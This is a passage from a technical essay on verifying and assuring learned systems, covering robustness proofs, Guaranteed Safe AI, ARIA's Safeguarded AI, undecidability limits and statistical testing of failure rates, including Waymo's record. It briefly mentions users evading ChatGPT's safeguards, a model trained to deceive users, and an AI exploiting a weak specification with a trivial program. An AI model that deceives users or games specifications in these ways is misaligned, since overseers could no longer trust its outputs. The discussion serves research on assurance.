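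Rounding caused trouble in the competition itself because earlier rules accepted counterexamples that met the conditions only approximately. So one tool could prove a property while another refuted a slightly relaxed version of it, and the rules could count both as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample must lie exactly within the permitted inputs. If its output violates the property only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the tool still gets its points, but the result can't overturn another tool's proof.

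This makes the scoring fairer but does not close the underlying gap. A few verifiers also account for rounding. PyRAT, which finished third, does so when it runs on an ordinary processor. Engineers who use a proof in a safety argument need to know which arithmetic the proof assumes and which the deployed system uses.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing avoids analysing the network's interior. In its best-known form, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published in 2019, a new classifier adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the original classifier on each copy, and returns the most common answer.

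A small change to the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so it can change the share of copies with each answer only slightly. If the noise in each pixel value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the original classifier gives the leading answer with probability at least *p* > 1/2, then no change of length less than

σ Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Here Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the number of standard deviations below which a bell-curve variable falls with probability *p*. The length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. The result holds for any classifier, however large.

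For *p* = 0.9 and σ = 0.25, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, the guaranteed distance is 0.32. Changing each of the 3,072 values in a small photograph by 1/255 moves it a distance of 0.22, which is within the guarantee, but changing each by 8/255 moves it 1.74, far outside the guarantee.

Nobody knows *p* exactly, so the method estimates it from samples and uses a value that is very probably below the true one. If 100,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, we can be 99.9 percent confident that *p* is at least 0.99993. This extends the guaranteed distance to 0.95, and adding more copies increases it only slowly. Each certificate has up to a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong, so we should allow for about one error per thousand certificates.

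The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, which needs many runs for each answer, not to the original network. More noise allows a larger guaranteed distance but hides more of the image, so accuracy falls. The method suits image classifiers too large for exact verifiers, but is less useful for a system that must answer in a single run.

### Proofs built from an explanation

Local robustness concerns only inputs near a given one. Proving a property for all inputs is harder, but understanding how the network works can make the proof much shorter. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this for networks trained to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, a task similar to the comparator's.

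Researchers trained 151 copies of a one-layer transformer with different random seeds. Each input was a list of four items with 64 possible values each, so they could test every network on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs. The average accuracy was 99.92 percent. Testing every input counts as a proof of accuracy, but it took about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations, and that number would grow exponentially with the length of the list.

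The researchers then worked out how the networks do the task. Attention gives each position in the list a weight and takes a weighted average of what it copies from them. In these networks, the weight depends almost entirely on the number at that position and grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1. The largest number therefore usually dominates the average, and the network outputs the number it has mostly copied.

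Because the order of the list hardly matters, the second proof only has to check lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. Where the explanation leaves something out, the proof assumes the values that would lower the network's accuracy most. It takes about 2²⁵ operations, about four million times fewer than the first proof, and guarantees an average accuracy of at least 95.3 percent.

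A still shorter proof uses the simple structure of the attention weights. It takes about 2²¹ operations but guarantees only 70 percent accuracy. The networks are as accurate as before, but the proof's worst-case assumptions lower the guarantee more. Each component contains small irregularities that look like noise, and the proof has to allow for the possibility that their harmful effects all add up. Gross and colleagues call these structureless errors and consider them the main obstacle to applying the method to larger networks.

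The proof covers every possible list, so a misleading sample can't make this kind of guarantee fail, as it can with the compression bounds for large language models. But the guarantee is only about average performance, so the network could still fail on the lists that matter most.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats the method as a research tool for grading explanations of networks, because a more faithful explanation allows a tighter bound and a simpler one allows a shorter proof.

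### Estimating when no proof is available

Worst-case assumptions are often far too pessimistic. If a thousand small errors can each shift an output by up to 0.01, a proof must allow for a total shift of 10. If the errors are unrelated and equally likely to go either way, their total is typically around 0.3 or less.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) defines a heuristic estimator, a procedure that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best estimate. The procedure treats two quantities as independent unless one of the arguments shows how they are related.

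Suppose the inputs to the two-input network above are uniformly random. Each ReLU is positive half the time, so if we presume independence, we estimate a probability of 1/4 that both are positive. Once we account for one ReLU's input being the negative of the other's, we correct the estimate to 0.

Such an estimate could be useful for networks too complicated to prove anything about, because further arguments should improve it. But it is not a guarantee, and it can be badly wrong if no one has noticed a relation between two parts of a network. A rare failure may depend on such a relation.

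The theory is also incomplete. The 2022 paper sets out requirements for an estimator but lists finding any estimator that meets them as an open problem. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) refines the requirements, arguing that a good estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors.

### What researchers have proved about language models

No one has proved that an unmodified large language model avoids a given kind of harmful answer on every prompt. There are too many prompts to check one by one. A vocabulary of 50,257 tokens gives about 10⁴⁷ sequences of just ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a verifier that can only query a model may have to try every sequence in the permitted set. For prompts of unlimited length, no algorithm can answer every question about transformers,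 even with access to the weights.

One response is to replace the transformer with something easier to analyse. Agarwal and colleagues convert a one-layer transformer into an approximate weighted automaton, a simple machine that moves between a fixed number of states. They also give a statistical test of whether a model's output distribution is close to that of such a machine. If a model passes, engineers could analyse the machine instead, but the conversion doesn't yet cover real language models, which have many layers.

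In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) learn programs from examples and then use existing verification tools to prove properties of them, taking at most 300 seconds for each task. The programs are written in C-RASP, a small language that can express many of the tasks that transformers learn well. For example, a program for checking balanced brackets counts the opening and closing brackets so far, and rejects the text if closing brackets ever outnumber opening ones or the totals differ at the end. The proofs apply only to the learned program, because a transformer trained on the same examples may have learned something else.

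The most detailed proof about a network the size of a real language model comes from Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*. The network is as large as the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The task is to choose whether a quotation should end with a single or a double quotation mark. Somani proved four properties of the part of the network that makes this choice:

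- It agrees with a short reference program on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list.
- Changes to a prompt that shouldn't matter don't change its choice.
- Each of its three connections is necessary for at least one prompt.
- Small changes to the numbers just before the output don't change its choice.

To get this far, Somani had to replace the attention function and another standard component with versions that are easier to analyse, and remove a step that rescales the numbers between layers. Removing that step barely affected the network's general performance at predicting text. Somani then replaced the attention heads involved in the task with short programs.

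Earlier attempts had failed to find a small part of the existing network that did the job exactly. On a similar task with brackets, exactness required all 144 attention heads. Somani concludes that at this scale "we must build the object we can verify".

Anyone could check the first property by running the network on 1,280 prompts, so it didn't really need a proof. The last property needed one because it covers infinitely many small changes. But the guarantee applies only to the listed prompts, and Somani reports an unlisted prompt on which the property fails. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic.

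Other proofs about language models do not establish whether their answers are acceptable. The compression bounds limit a model's average error at predicting text. Cryptographic methods can prove that a provider ran a particular model correctly without revealing its weights. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes a system that produces such a proof for GPT-2 in under 25 seconds. The proof would show that the promised model produced an answer, but the answer could still be dangerous.

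A more modest goal is to prove that unsafe answers are rare. A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a prompt, so the chance of an unsafe one is a definite number, but computing it usually takes far too much work. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) develops mathematically valid bounds on this chance, whereas earlier methods gave only estimates of unknown accuracy. To use such a bound, someone must first define "unsafe" precisely enough for a program to recognise it, and that definition can't be derived from the model's weights.

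## Guarantees that need more than the network: world models, limits and verified software

If a chatbot answers a question about a painkiller with "two tablets every four hours", the answer may suit an adult and poison a small child. The text is the same, so no analysis of the network alone can establish that the answer is harmless. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes specifications that relate inputs to outputs from those that relate inputs to outcomes. The proofs in the previous section relate inputs to outputs. "Causes no harm" is a claim about outcomes, and proving it requires a mathematical description of what happens after the system produces its output.

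### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues propose that powerful AI systems should have quantitative safety guarantees, and they call the family of methods that could provide them Guaranteed Safe AI. Each method has three parts. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The verifier produces a certificate that others can check. Nobody has to understand how the AI system works, because the verifier can check each output before it takes effect.

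Their argument for this is that testing is weak. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day. An adversary may always be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs.

The strongest guarantee would be a proof that the system meets the specification on every input. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept a proved upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of such a limit that converges with more computation. They grade each of the three parts by how much safety it would provide if it succeeded. The table lists some of their levels.

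| Part | Low levels | Middle levels | High levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 0: none, only assumptions implicit in the training data. 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 4: models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law. 5: none needed, because the specification covers every possible world |
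| Specification (0–7) | 1: the intuitions of human judges. 2: ordinary language, interpreted by an opaque AI system | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties. 4: logic that relies on neural networks to recognise human concepts | 6: hand-written rules for comprehensive properties. 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier (0–10) | 1: improvised tests. 4: an automated search for inputs that cause failures | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever. 8: the same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered | 9: a proved limit on the probability of failure. 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

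A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. One system can mix levels, for example with a strict model of its sensors and a looser model of the people around it.

### The pressure vessel, worked through

The pressure vessel from earlier sections shows what each part must supply. Suppose the vessel is safe below 70 units of pressure. The specification is that the true pressure never reaches 70. The world model consists of limits that engineers have measured:

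- The sensor's reading is always within 3 units of the true pressure.
- The pressure rises by at most 2 units a second while the pump runs.
- The controller checks the reading every second. Once it cuts the power, the pump takes at most 4 seconds to stop, and the pressure then stops rising.

The verifier first proves that the learned comparator returns "first" for every reading above the limit of 50, which it can do by bounding the network's outputs. It then combines this result with the world model. If the controller leaves the pump on after a check, the reading was at most 50, so the true pressure was at most 53. At the next check the pressure is at most 55. If the controller cuts the power then, the pressure can rise by at most another 8 units before the pump stops. The pressure therefore never exceeds 63.

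The flawed comparator from the section on inductive learning leaves the pump on at readings from 51 to 60. With that comparator the same calculation gives 60 + 3 + 2 + 8 = 73, so the verifier can't prove the system safe.

This world model is a sound overapproximation because it sets limits that the true pressure must stay within, rather than predicting the pressure at a given moment. But if the pressure can actually rise by 4 units a second, it could reach 50 + 3 + 4 + 16 = 73 even with a correct comparator. The proof would still contain no error, so checking it would not reveal the problem. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want software to compare the world model with observations while the system runs, and to switch to a backup when they disagree.

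### What the critics dispute

Engineers can measure everything the vessel's model needs. The proposal also lists household robots, medical diagnosis and stabilising the climate as applications, but critics doubt that anyone can write adequate models for those.

DNA synthesis machines are a good test of the dispute. Dalrymple and colleagues describe an AI agent that would verify that the risk of harmful uses of any given sequence stays below a set limit. Critics reply that biologists are nowhere near being able to predict what a new virus would do to a human body. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the proposal, answered in a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) that nobody meant to determine automatically which sequences are safe. A biosafety board could list the allowed sequences, and the proof would only have to show that an AI can't make the machine produce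 anything else. This is much more plausible, but it guarantees less than the example Dalrymple and colleagues give, because people make the biological judgement and the proof covers only access to the machine.

Ammann replies that a world model must be sound but need not be exact. For example, a model that only puts the temperature below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the temperature. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects that the scheme only moves the problem, since someone must still show that the world model matches the world. Responding to Ammann, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that overapproximations can be both sound and informative. Another reader asked how anyone would produce such an overapproximation for human psychology.

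Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling a person as a set of possible behaviours and requiring the system to be safe under all of them. If the set includes dangerous reactions to harmless advice, the verifier will reject nearly all advice, but if the set leaves those reactions out, the model may be unsound.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system able to reliably carry out complicated harmful plans would need an accurate model of the world, so accurate models must be possible. But such a model could be encoded in a network's weights, where no one can audit it. They acknowledge that a model of human behaviour may have to trade accuracy against readability.

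Another objection concerns the word "guarantee". Engineers estimate how often physical systems fail, largely from past results, and don't treat the estimates as proofs. Martinez Suñe, replying to this criticism, pointed out that the approach doesn't depend on a failure rate of zero, because a specification may allow a small probability of harm. That is an accurate account of the proposal, but the probability still has to come from somewhere. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for one case. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe over *n* steps is actually safe with probability at least

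(1 − ε)^*n*.

Over a thousand steps, an ε of one in a million gives a guarantee of 99.9 percent, but an ε of one in a thousand gives only 37 percent. Someone has to estimate ε by observing the world, because no proof supplies it, so the guarantee depends on an empirical argument.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that "harm" is a vague term to use in a specification, and that a measurable substitute can stop matching actual harm once a capable system optimises for it. They argue that a requirement on a whole system can be easier to write than one on its parts. Engineers can state that a car must not hit anyone, even though they can't define which arrangements of pixels show a person. This helps with cars, but less with a chatbot, whose possible harms are much more varied. A verifier also can't perform validation, which Bloomfield and Rushby leave to judgement.

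### How Safeguarded AI changed its aims

The largest public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It has a budget of £59 million, according to a funding notice (Innovate UK Business Connect, *ARIA*). The programme runs from mid-2024 to late 2027. According to the new thesis its director set out in May 2026 (Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*), the programme originally aimed to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind "gatekeepers" that verify what it does.

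Both aims have since changed. ARIA (2025) confirmed in an interview that the programme had abandoned its selection of a machine-learning team. Ammann explains that AI had progressed faster than expected, so £18 million meant for adapting models went to tools for writing and checking formal models and proofs. Ammann also thinks a timely international consensus on gatekeepers is less likely than before. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. A call for proposals that opened in May 2026 offers each team between £2.5 million and £3.5 million to build a verified security product, which a second team will attack with the help of AI.

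HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, set a precedent for this. In the programme, verified components such as the seL4 microkernel withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Software suits the method because a programming language can have an exact mathematical meaning and the world model needs little more than assumptions about the hardware and the attacker.

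The new direction therefore avoids the critics' hardest objections without answering them. Ammann still hopes to extend the tools to power grids, medical devices and scientific models, but expects the most important applications to come after the programme ends. Critics had also asked how someone who receives a proof can know that it describes the system they actually have, and the thesis lists this as an open problem.

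### Rice's theorem

Some researchers argue that safety guarantees for advanced AI are impossible in principle, whatever the world model. They usually rely on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It shows that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

Any program *Q* can be extended into a new program that first runs *Q* and then does something unsafe. If *Q* itself does nothing unsafe, the new program is unsafe exactly when *Q* eventually stops. A procedure that could identify every unsafe program could therefore determine whether any given program stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that. Alfonseca and colleagues concluded that nobody can ensure that a superintelligent system is safe. In its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021),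 the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk argued that the theorem rules out a single procedure for all programs, whereas engineers want to prove things about particular ones. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no method can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

Rice's theorem also assumes programs that may run forever. A fixed network with a maximum input length performs a limited number of operations on each of finitely many inputs, so in principle someone could check them all. The obstacle is the amount of computation this would take, as with the NP-complete queries in the previous section.

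The theorem matters more when a language model writes and runs programs, as coding agents do. No procedure can correctly sort all the programs such an agent might write into safe and unsafe. But engineers can limit the programs' time and memory, or run only programs that come with a proof of safety. Requiring a proof blocks some safe programs, which is often acceptable.

### A limit based on complexity

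Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, claims a limit that would apply even to single outputs. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string *x*, written *K*(*x*), is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Hasan encodes an input, an output and a policy together as *x*, and writes *P*(*x*) for the claim that the output complies with the policy. The theorem is that for any sound formal system, once *n* is large enough, the system can't prove any statement of the form

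*P*(*x*) and *K*(*x*) > *n*.

To see why, suppose it could prove such statements for arbitrarily large *n*. A program could then list the system's proofs until it found a proof of such a statement for a given *n*, and print the *x* in that proof. The program consists of a fixed part and the number *n*, which takes about log *n* bits. For large *n* the program would be shorter than *n* bits, so *K*(*x*) would be less than *n*, and the system would have proved something false.

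The theorem is correct, but it doesn't imply Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant output of high complexity. Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s that the second half of the statement, *K*(*x*) > *n*, is unprovable on its own for large *n*, but a verifier doesn't need to prove it. If the policy is that a comparator must name the larger of two numbers, a program can prove that an answer complies by comparing the digits, however long and random they are, without establishing their complexity.

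The conclusion can hold for policies that no program can check, but that already follows from ordinary undecidability. Hasan also assumes compliant instances of unlimited length, which a network with bounded inputs can't produce. The proposed remedy, attaching a proof to each output, conflicts with the conclusion because a fixed checker that accepts the proof has certified the output.

### The consistent reasoning paradox

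In 2024 Alexander Bastounis and colleagues published a third result, directly about behavioural consistency, which they call the consistent reasoning paradox. They proved that on some problems, including some in basic arithmetic, any AI that always answers and handles all equivalent wordings will be wrong infinitely often. A different AI can solve the same problems without error if it only has to handle one wording of each.

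A comparator, a program that compares two whole numbers, shows how this can happen. Its task is easy when both numbers are written as digits. But suppose it must also accept any description that specifies a number, such as "the number that is 1 if program *Q* eventually stops, and 0 if it never does". Comparing this number with 0 means determining whether *Q* stops. A comparator that always answers must therefore be wrong for infinitely many *Q*. If it were wrong for only finitely many, adding a list of corrections would give the procedure that Turing proved impossible.

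The result depends on an unlimited supply of problems and wordings. A fixed network has finitely many possible inputs, so there is a table that lists a correct answer for every input that has one, although perhaps no one could find it. The paradox therefore doesn't show that a given network must contradict itself on prompts it can accept, but it does rule out a general-purpose assistant that answers every question correctly, however it is phrased. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that a trustworthy system must sometimes answer "I don't know". A network verifier effectively does this when it times out.

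### Proofs that machines write and check

Despite these results, people can still prove particular programs correct, and AI has made this much less work. Donaldson dates the change to the best models of late 2025. Proofs are hard to find but easy to check, so a language model can propose one and a small conventional program can accept or reject it. A model's mistakes waste time, but they can't make a sound checker accept an invalid proof. With a model's help, Donaldson proved a sizeable result in the proof assistant Lean without having used Lean before. Models are also getting better at repairing proofs after the code changes, which was slow work for the seL4 team.

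Donaldson expects less change in fully automatic verification, because a language model can't reduce the number of states a system can be in. Network verifiers face a similar limit when they have to split a problem into too many cases.

A proof checker also can't detect a mistake in the specification. Suppose the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets it, and the proof is trivial. A programmer who knows what sorting is for is unlikely to write that program, but an AI system searching for any code with a valid proof might. When people had to write proofs by hand, they spent months with a specification, which gave them time to notice such gaps. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proofs, what people have to trust will increasingly be the specifications and assumptions. The programme is funding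 tools that help people find hidden assumptions and awkward cases.

Language models can draft specifications too, but these are harder to check than proofs. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and identified specification as the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Newer models may do better, but a proof checker can't confirm this because it checks only the formal version. A person or another fallible model must compare that version with the original request. Dantas and colleagues also found no system that gives an agent's plan a formally grounded guarantee for the whole task.

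### Proving that a server runs the network faithfully

Donaldson and colleagues recently began Keystone, a project at Imperial College London and EPFL in Switzerland. It applies these methods to the software that runs language models for users, and Safeguarded AI funds it through the cybersecurity call. A fault in this software could leak one customer's data to another when their requests share a processor, or let an attacker shut down a service that many organisations depend on.

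The software has an unusually clear specification. A transformer computes its prediction of the next token from the weights and the preceding tokens by a definite mathematical function. Real servers compute it in complicated ways to save time and memory. They scatter intermediate results across memory, reuse work when two prompts begin with the same text, and add new requests to a batch that is already running. Keystone aims to prove that none of this changes the result. If *N*_*W*(*x*) is the network's output on prompt *x* with weights *W*, and *S*(*W*, *x*) is the server's, the theorem would be roughly

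*S*(*W*, *x*) = *N*_*W*(*x*) for all weights *W* and all prompts *x*.

This holds for all weights, including those of a carefully trained model, a model trained to deceive its users, and a model with random weights, so it can't be evidence that any of them behaves well. Proving that a model behaves well would take a theorem that *N*_*W*(*x*) is acceptable for every *x* with one particular *W*, and nobody has a definition of "acceptable" to use in that theorem.

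The server's theorem would still make proofs about networks more useful. If someone proves a narrower property of *N*_*W*, the theorem implies that the running service has that property too, but only if both proofs assume the same arithmetic, including rounding.

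## What testing can establish about failure rates

Nobody can yet prove that a chatbot's answers are acceptable, but people can sample its answers and count the bad ones. They can test a driverless car, or any other learned system that lacks a full specification, in a similar way. A long run without failures is evidence that failures are rare, and a short calculation gives an upper bound on their likely rate.

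### Tests without a failure

Suppose a system fails on each use with probability *p*, whatever happened on earlier uses. It passes *n* tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers who want to claim, with confidence 1 − α, that the failure probability is at most *p* need enough tests that any worse system would pass them all with probability below α. This requires

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ α, or *n* ≥ ln(1/α) / −ln(1 − *p*) ≈ ln(1/α) / *p*.

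For 95 percent confidence, ln(1/α) is about 3. Supporting a claim of at most one failure in a thousand therefore takes 2,995 tests without a failure, and supporting a claim of one in a million takes about 3 million. Raising the confidence adds fewer tests than lowering the failure rate, since 99.9 percent confidence in one in a thousand takes 6,905 tests. The formula is the one from the section on inductive learning, applied to a single candidate rule because training picks the system before testing starts. Examples that influenced the training therefore don't count as tests.

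If testers see one failure and leave the system unchanged, they need about 4,740 tests instead of 2,995 to support the same claim. If they repair the system, it counts as a new one and they have to start the count again. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes restarting the count after a repair as the usual practice for reactor protection systems.

The 95 percent is the minimum chance that a bad system would fail testing, not the chance that a system that passed is good. Suppose 10,000 systems are tested, of which 100 never fail and the rest fail slightly more than once in a thousand uses. All 100 perfect systems will pass all 2,995 tests, but so will about 495 of the flawed ones. A system that passes therefore has only a 17 percent chance of being perfect. How confident testers should be in a system that passes depends on what they had reason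 to believe beforehand.

### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation rules require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the total operational life of all aircraft of one type. Bloomfield and Rushby put that life at 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes, which gives a target of about 10⁻⁹ failures per hour.

If all failure rates are assumed equally likely before testing, a system that has run for *n* hours without failing has a probability of *n*/(*n* + *t*) of lasting another *t* hours. This probability is one half when *t* = *n*, so a system must run for a billion hours without failing, or around 115,000 years, to have an even chance of lasting a billion more. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take more than a century. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour would take three times as long.

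Two 1993 papers made this argument well known. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that no statistical method avoids the problem. Running several separately written programs together would help if they failed independently, but testing can't establish independence at such low failure rates either. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini examined what other evidence could add and concluded that a claim about how a system will behave over a much longer period than anyone has observed has to rest mostly on what people believed before observing it.

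According to Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Western aviation authorities ask developers to show that they followed good practice, but don't ask for a probability that the software contains design faults. The UK's nuclear regulator asks for evidence of good practice and for independent checks, including statistical tests. Such tests are feasible partly because a reactor has several layers of protection, so no single system has to meet an extreme reliability target.

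### What prior confidence adds

As far as their safety record can show, airliners meet their target without 115,000 years of testing. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that engineers examine the software's design and construction closely enough to be fairly confident that it has no dangerous faults. A modest amount of testing can then support a much stronger claim than it could alone.

Bayesian inference is the standard way to combine the two kinds of evidence. It starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it as results come in. But few engineers can justify a complete prior. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that when the data contain few or no failures, the conclusion is very sensitive to assumptions about the prior and can therefore be dangerously unsound.

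Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. In the version Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, developed, the assessor gives only the probability *P* that the system has no relevant faults. They proved that the most pessimistic prior then puts all the remaining probability on a single failure rate *q*. After *n* hours without failure, the chance of *t* more is

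(*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)^(*n* + *t*)) / (*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)^*n*),

and the method uses whichever *q* makes this smallest. If *q* were very high, the fault would almost certainly have shown itself during the *n* hours. If it were very low, the fault would hardly matter in the next *t*. The worst value lies between these. For *P* = 95 percent and *t* = 10*n*, it is a fault that causes one failure about every 4*n* hours.

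The table gives the resulting chance of no failure. Its first row uses the *n*/(*n* + *t*) formula, and the other rows give the worst case.

| Prior confidence in no faults | Next *n* hours | Next 5*n* hours | Next 10*n* hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, all failure rates equally likely | 50% | 17% | 9% |
| 50% | 83% | 65% | 60% |
| 90% | 97% | 94% | 93% |
| 95% | 99% | 97% | 96% |

According to Bloomfield and Rushby's rule, if we are 95 percent confident that a system has no faults, *n* hours without failure make another 10*n* likely. A system without faults never fails, so that prior confidence already implies at least a 95 percent chance of surviving any period. The testing adds only about one percentage point, bringing the probability to about 96 percent.

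The prior therefore needs good support. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest basing it on an organisation's record of similar products that ran for years without trouble, or on the share of all faults that its checks are known to catch. Both are imperfect, because nobody can be certain that an earlier product had no faults.

A small doubt about whether a system is as safe as intended can also account for most of the risk. Strigini (2025) supposes that 90 percent of newly certified airliner models have an accident probability of 10⁻⁷ per flight and the other 10 percent have a probability of 10⁻². A passenger who doesn't know which kind they are flying on faces a risk of about 10⁻³, ten thousand times the intended figure. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini's *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* cites the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as cases where advance assessments were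 badly wrong.

### Starting with a small fleet

When a system first enters service, its manufacturer needs confidence only in the first period of operation, not in a billion hours. Bloomfield and Rushby suppose that a new system will run for 100,000 hours in its first year. With the tenfold multiplier, 10,000 hours of testing are enough to start. A first year without failures then supports a longer second period, and so on, in a process they call bootstrapping.

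A growing fleet uses up its confidence faster than the multiplier suggests. If a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate, the total distance driven grows with the square of the time. Suppose each mile without an accident justifies *k* more, and the fleet has operated for a time *T*. Bishop and colleagues show that the justified period ahead is then only

(√(*k* + 1) − 1) *T*.

If a factory adds to a fleet at a constant rate, then after one year of operation the fleet needs another 2.3 years to add ten times the operating hours it has already accumulated (*k* = 10). After five years, it needs about 7.2 more years to add five times its accumulated hours (*k* = 5), or 5.8 if a second identical factory opens at that point.

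Philip Koopman, an engineer specialising in driverless car safety, objects that bootstrapping exposes the public to undue risk. Bloomfield and Rushby report that Koopman accepts bootstrapping when it rests on justified prior confidence. But in the talk *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), Koopman also rejects both phased deployment of updates and arguments that a system is "probably perfect", and proposes building confidence in the safety case instead of in the mileage.

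Bloomfield and Rushby concede that early users face a higher estimated risk than later ones, but consider this ethical because the initial risk is already tolerable and experience only lowers the estimate. This is a fair answer when the prior is well founded. If it isn't, early users and others on the road may face more than a tolerable risk, and most of them never agreed to take part.

### Why a learned component cannot borrow this prior

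Engineers become confident that software has no faults by checking its design against a specification, but a learned component usually has neither a specification nor a readable design. Bensalem and colleagues add that failures of learned models are so easy to find that a perfect model for a real-world task seems unlikely. The examples in earlier sections support this: KataGo misjudged rings of stones, and the best models on *Humanity's First Exam* still failed some easy questions on nearly every try. However, if a network has a proof of the property that matters, as some of the aircraft advisory networks do, the proof can supply the prior for that property.

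Bishop and colleagues don't expect substantial confidence that general-purpose driverless cars have zero faults. For early trials they use a weaker belief, for example 80 percent confidence that accidents happen at most once in 100 million kilometres. At that rate, a million kilometres of trials would produce about 0.01 accidents on average, which is close enough to zero for the zero-fault calculation to remain approximately valid. If a decision maker accepts a 10 percent risk of an accident during the trials, each month without one justifies three more vehicle-months. But one accident would be expected over 100 million kilometres, so the approximation fails long before mass deployment. The 80 percent confidence must also be based on simulation, track tests and comparisons with similar systems, so it is itself an empirical claim.

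If we rule out the possibility that a system has no faults, passing more tests can reduce confidence in it when the tests may not be independent, for instance because 3,000 prompts came from five templates. Suppose a system has a 1 percent chance of failing, but all the tests are effectively the same test. It passes a million of them 99 percent of the time. A much better system that fails once in 100,000 independent tests would pass a million only 0.005 percent of the time. A million passes are therefore stronger evidence for the worse system with repetitive tests. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* shows that this reversal can't happen if the system may have no faults, because a fault-free system passes any number of tests of any kind.

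### Driverless cars

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the failure-free formula to driving. The United States has about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 percent confidence that a driverless car is no worse than human drivers, it must drive 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million, miles without a death. Estimating its death rate to within 20 percent would take about 96 deaths, which would mean driving about 8.8 billion miles if it were as dangerous as a human driver. Bishop and colleagues note that 69 million miles would be enough to show the car is no worse than human drivers for someone already 90 percent confident that it was a hundred times safer than they are.

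Waymo, the largest driverless taxi company, has now driven almost exactly the first distance. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its vehicles with the average passenger vehicle on the same kinds of street in the same areas, excluding freeways and giving more weight to the districts where it drives most. The counts below follow from its published reductions. The intervals are calculated from the Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of rare events, with the human rates taken as exact.

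| Crashes involving | Expected at the human rate | Waymo's | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag deploying in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

These differences are far too large to be chance. Waymo publishes the figures itself, but companies must report such crashes to the federal safety regulator, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. Waymo also counts crashes that other drivers caused. By its figures, injury crashes at intersections fell by 96 percent, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48 percent. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across all companies' driverless cars, without using mileage, and finds a pattern consistent with the reduction at intersections.

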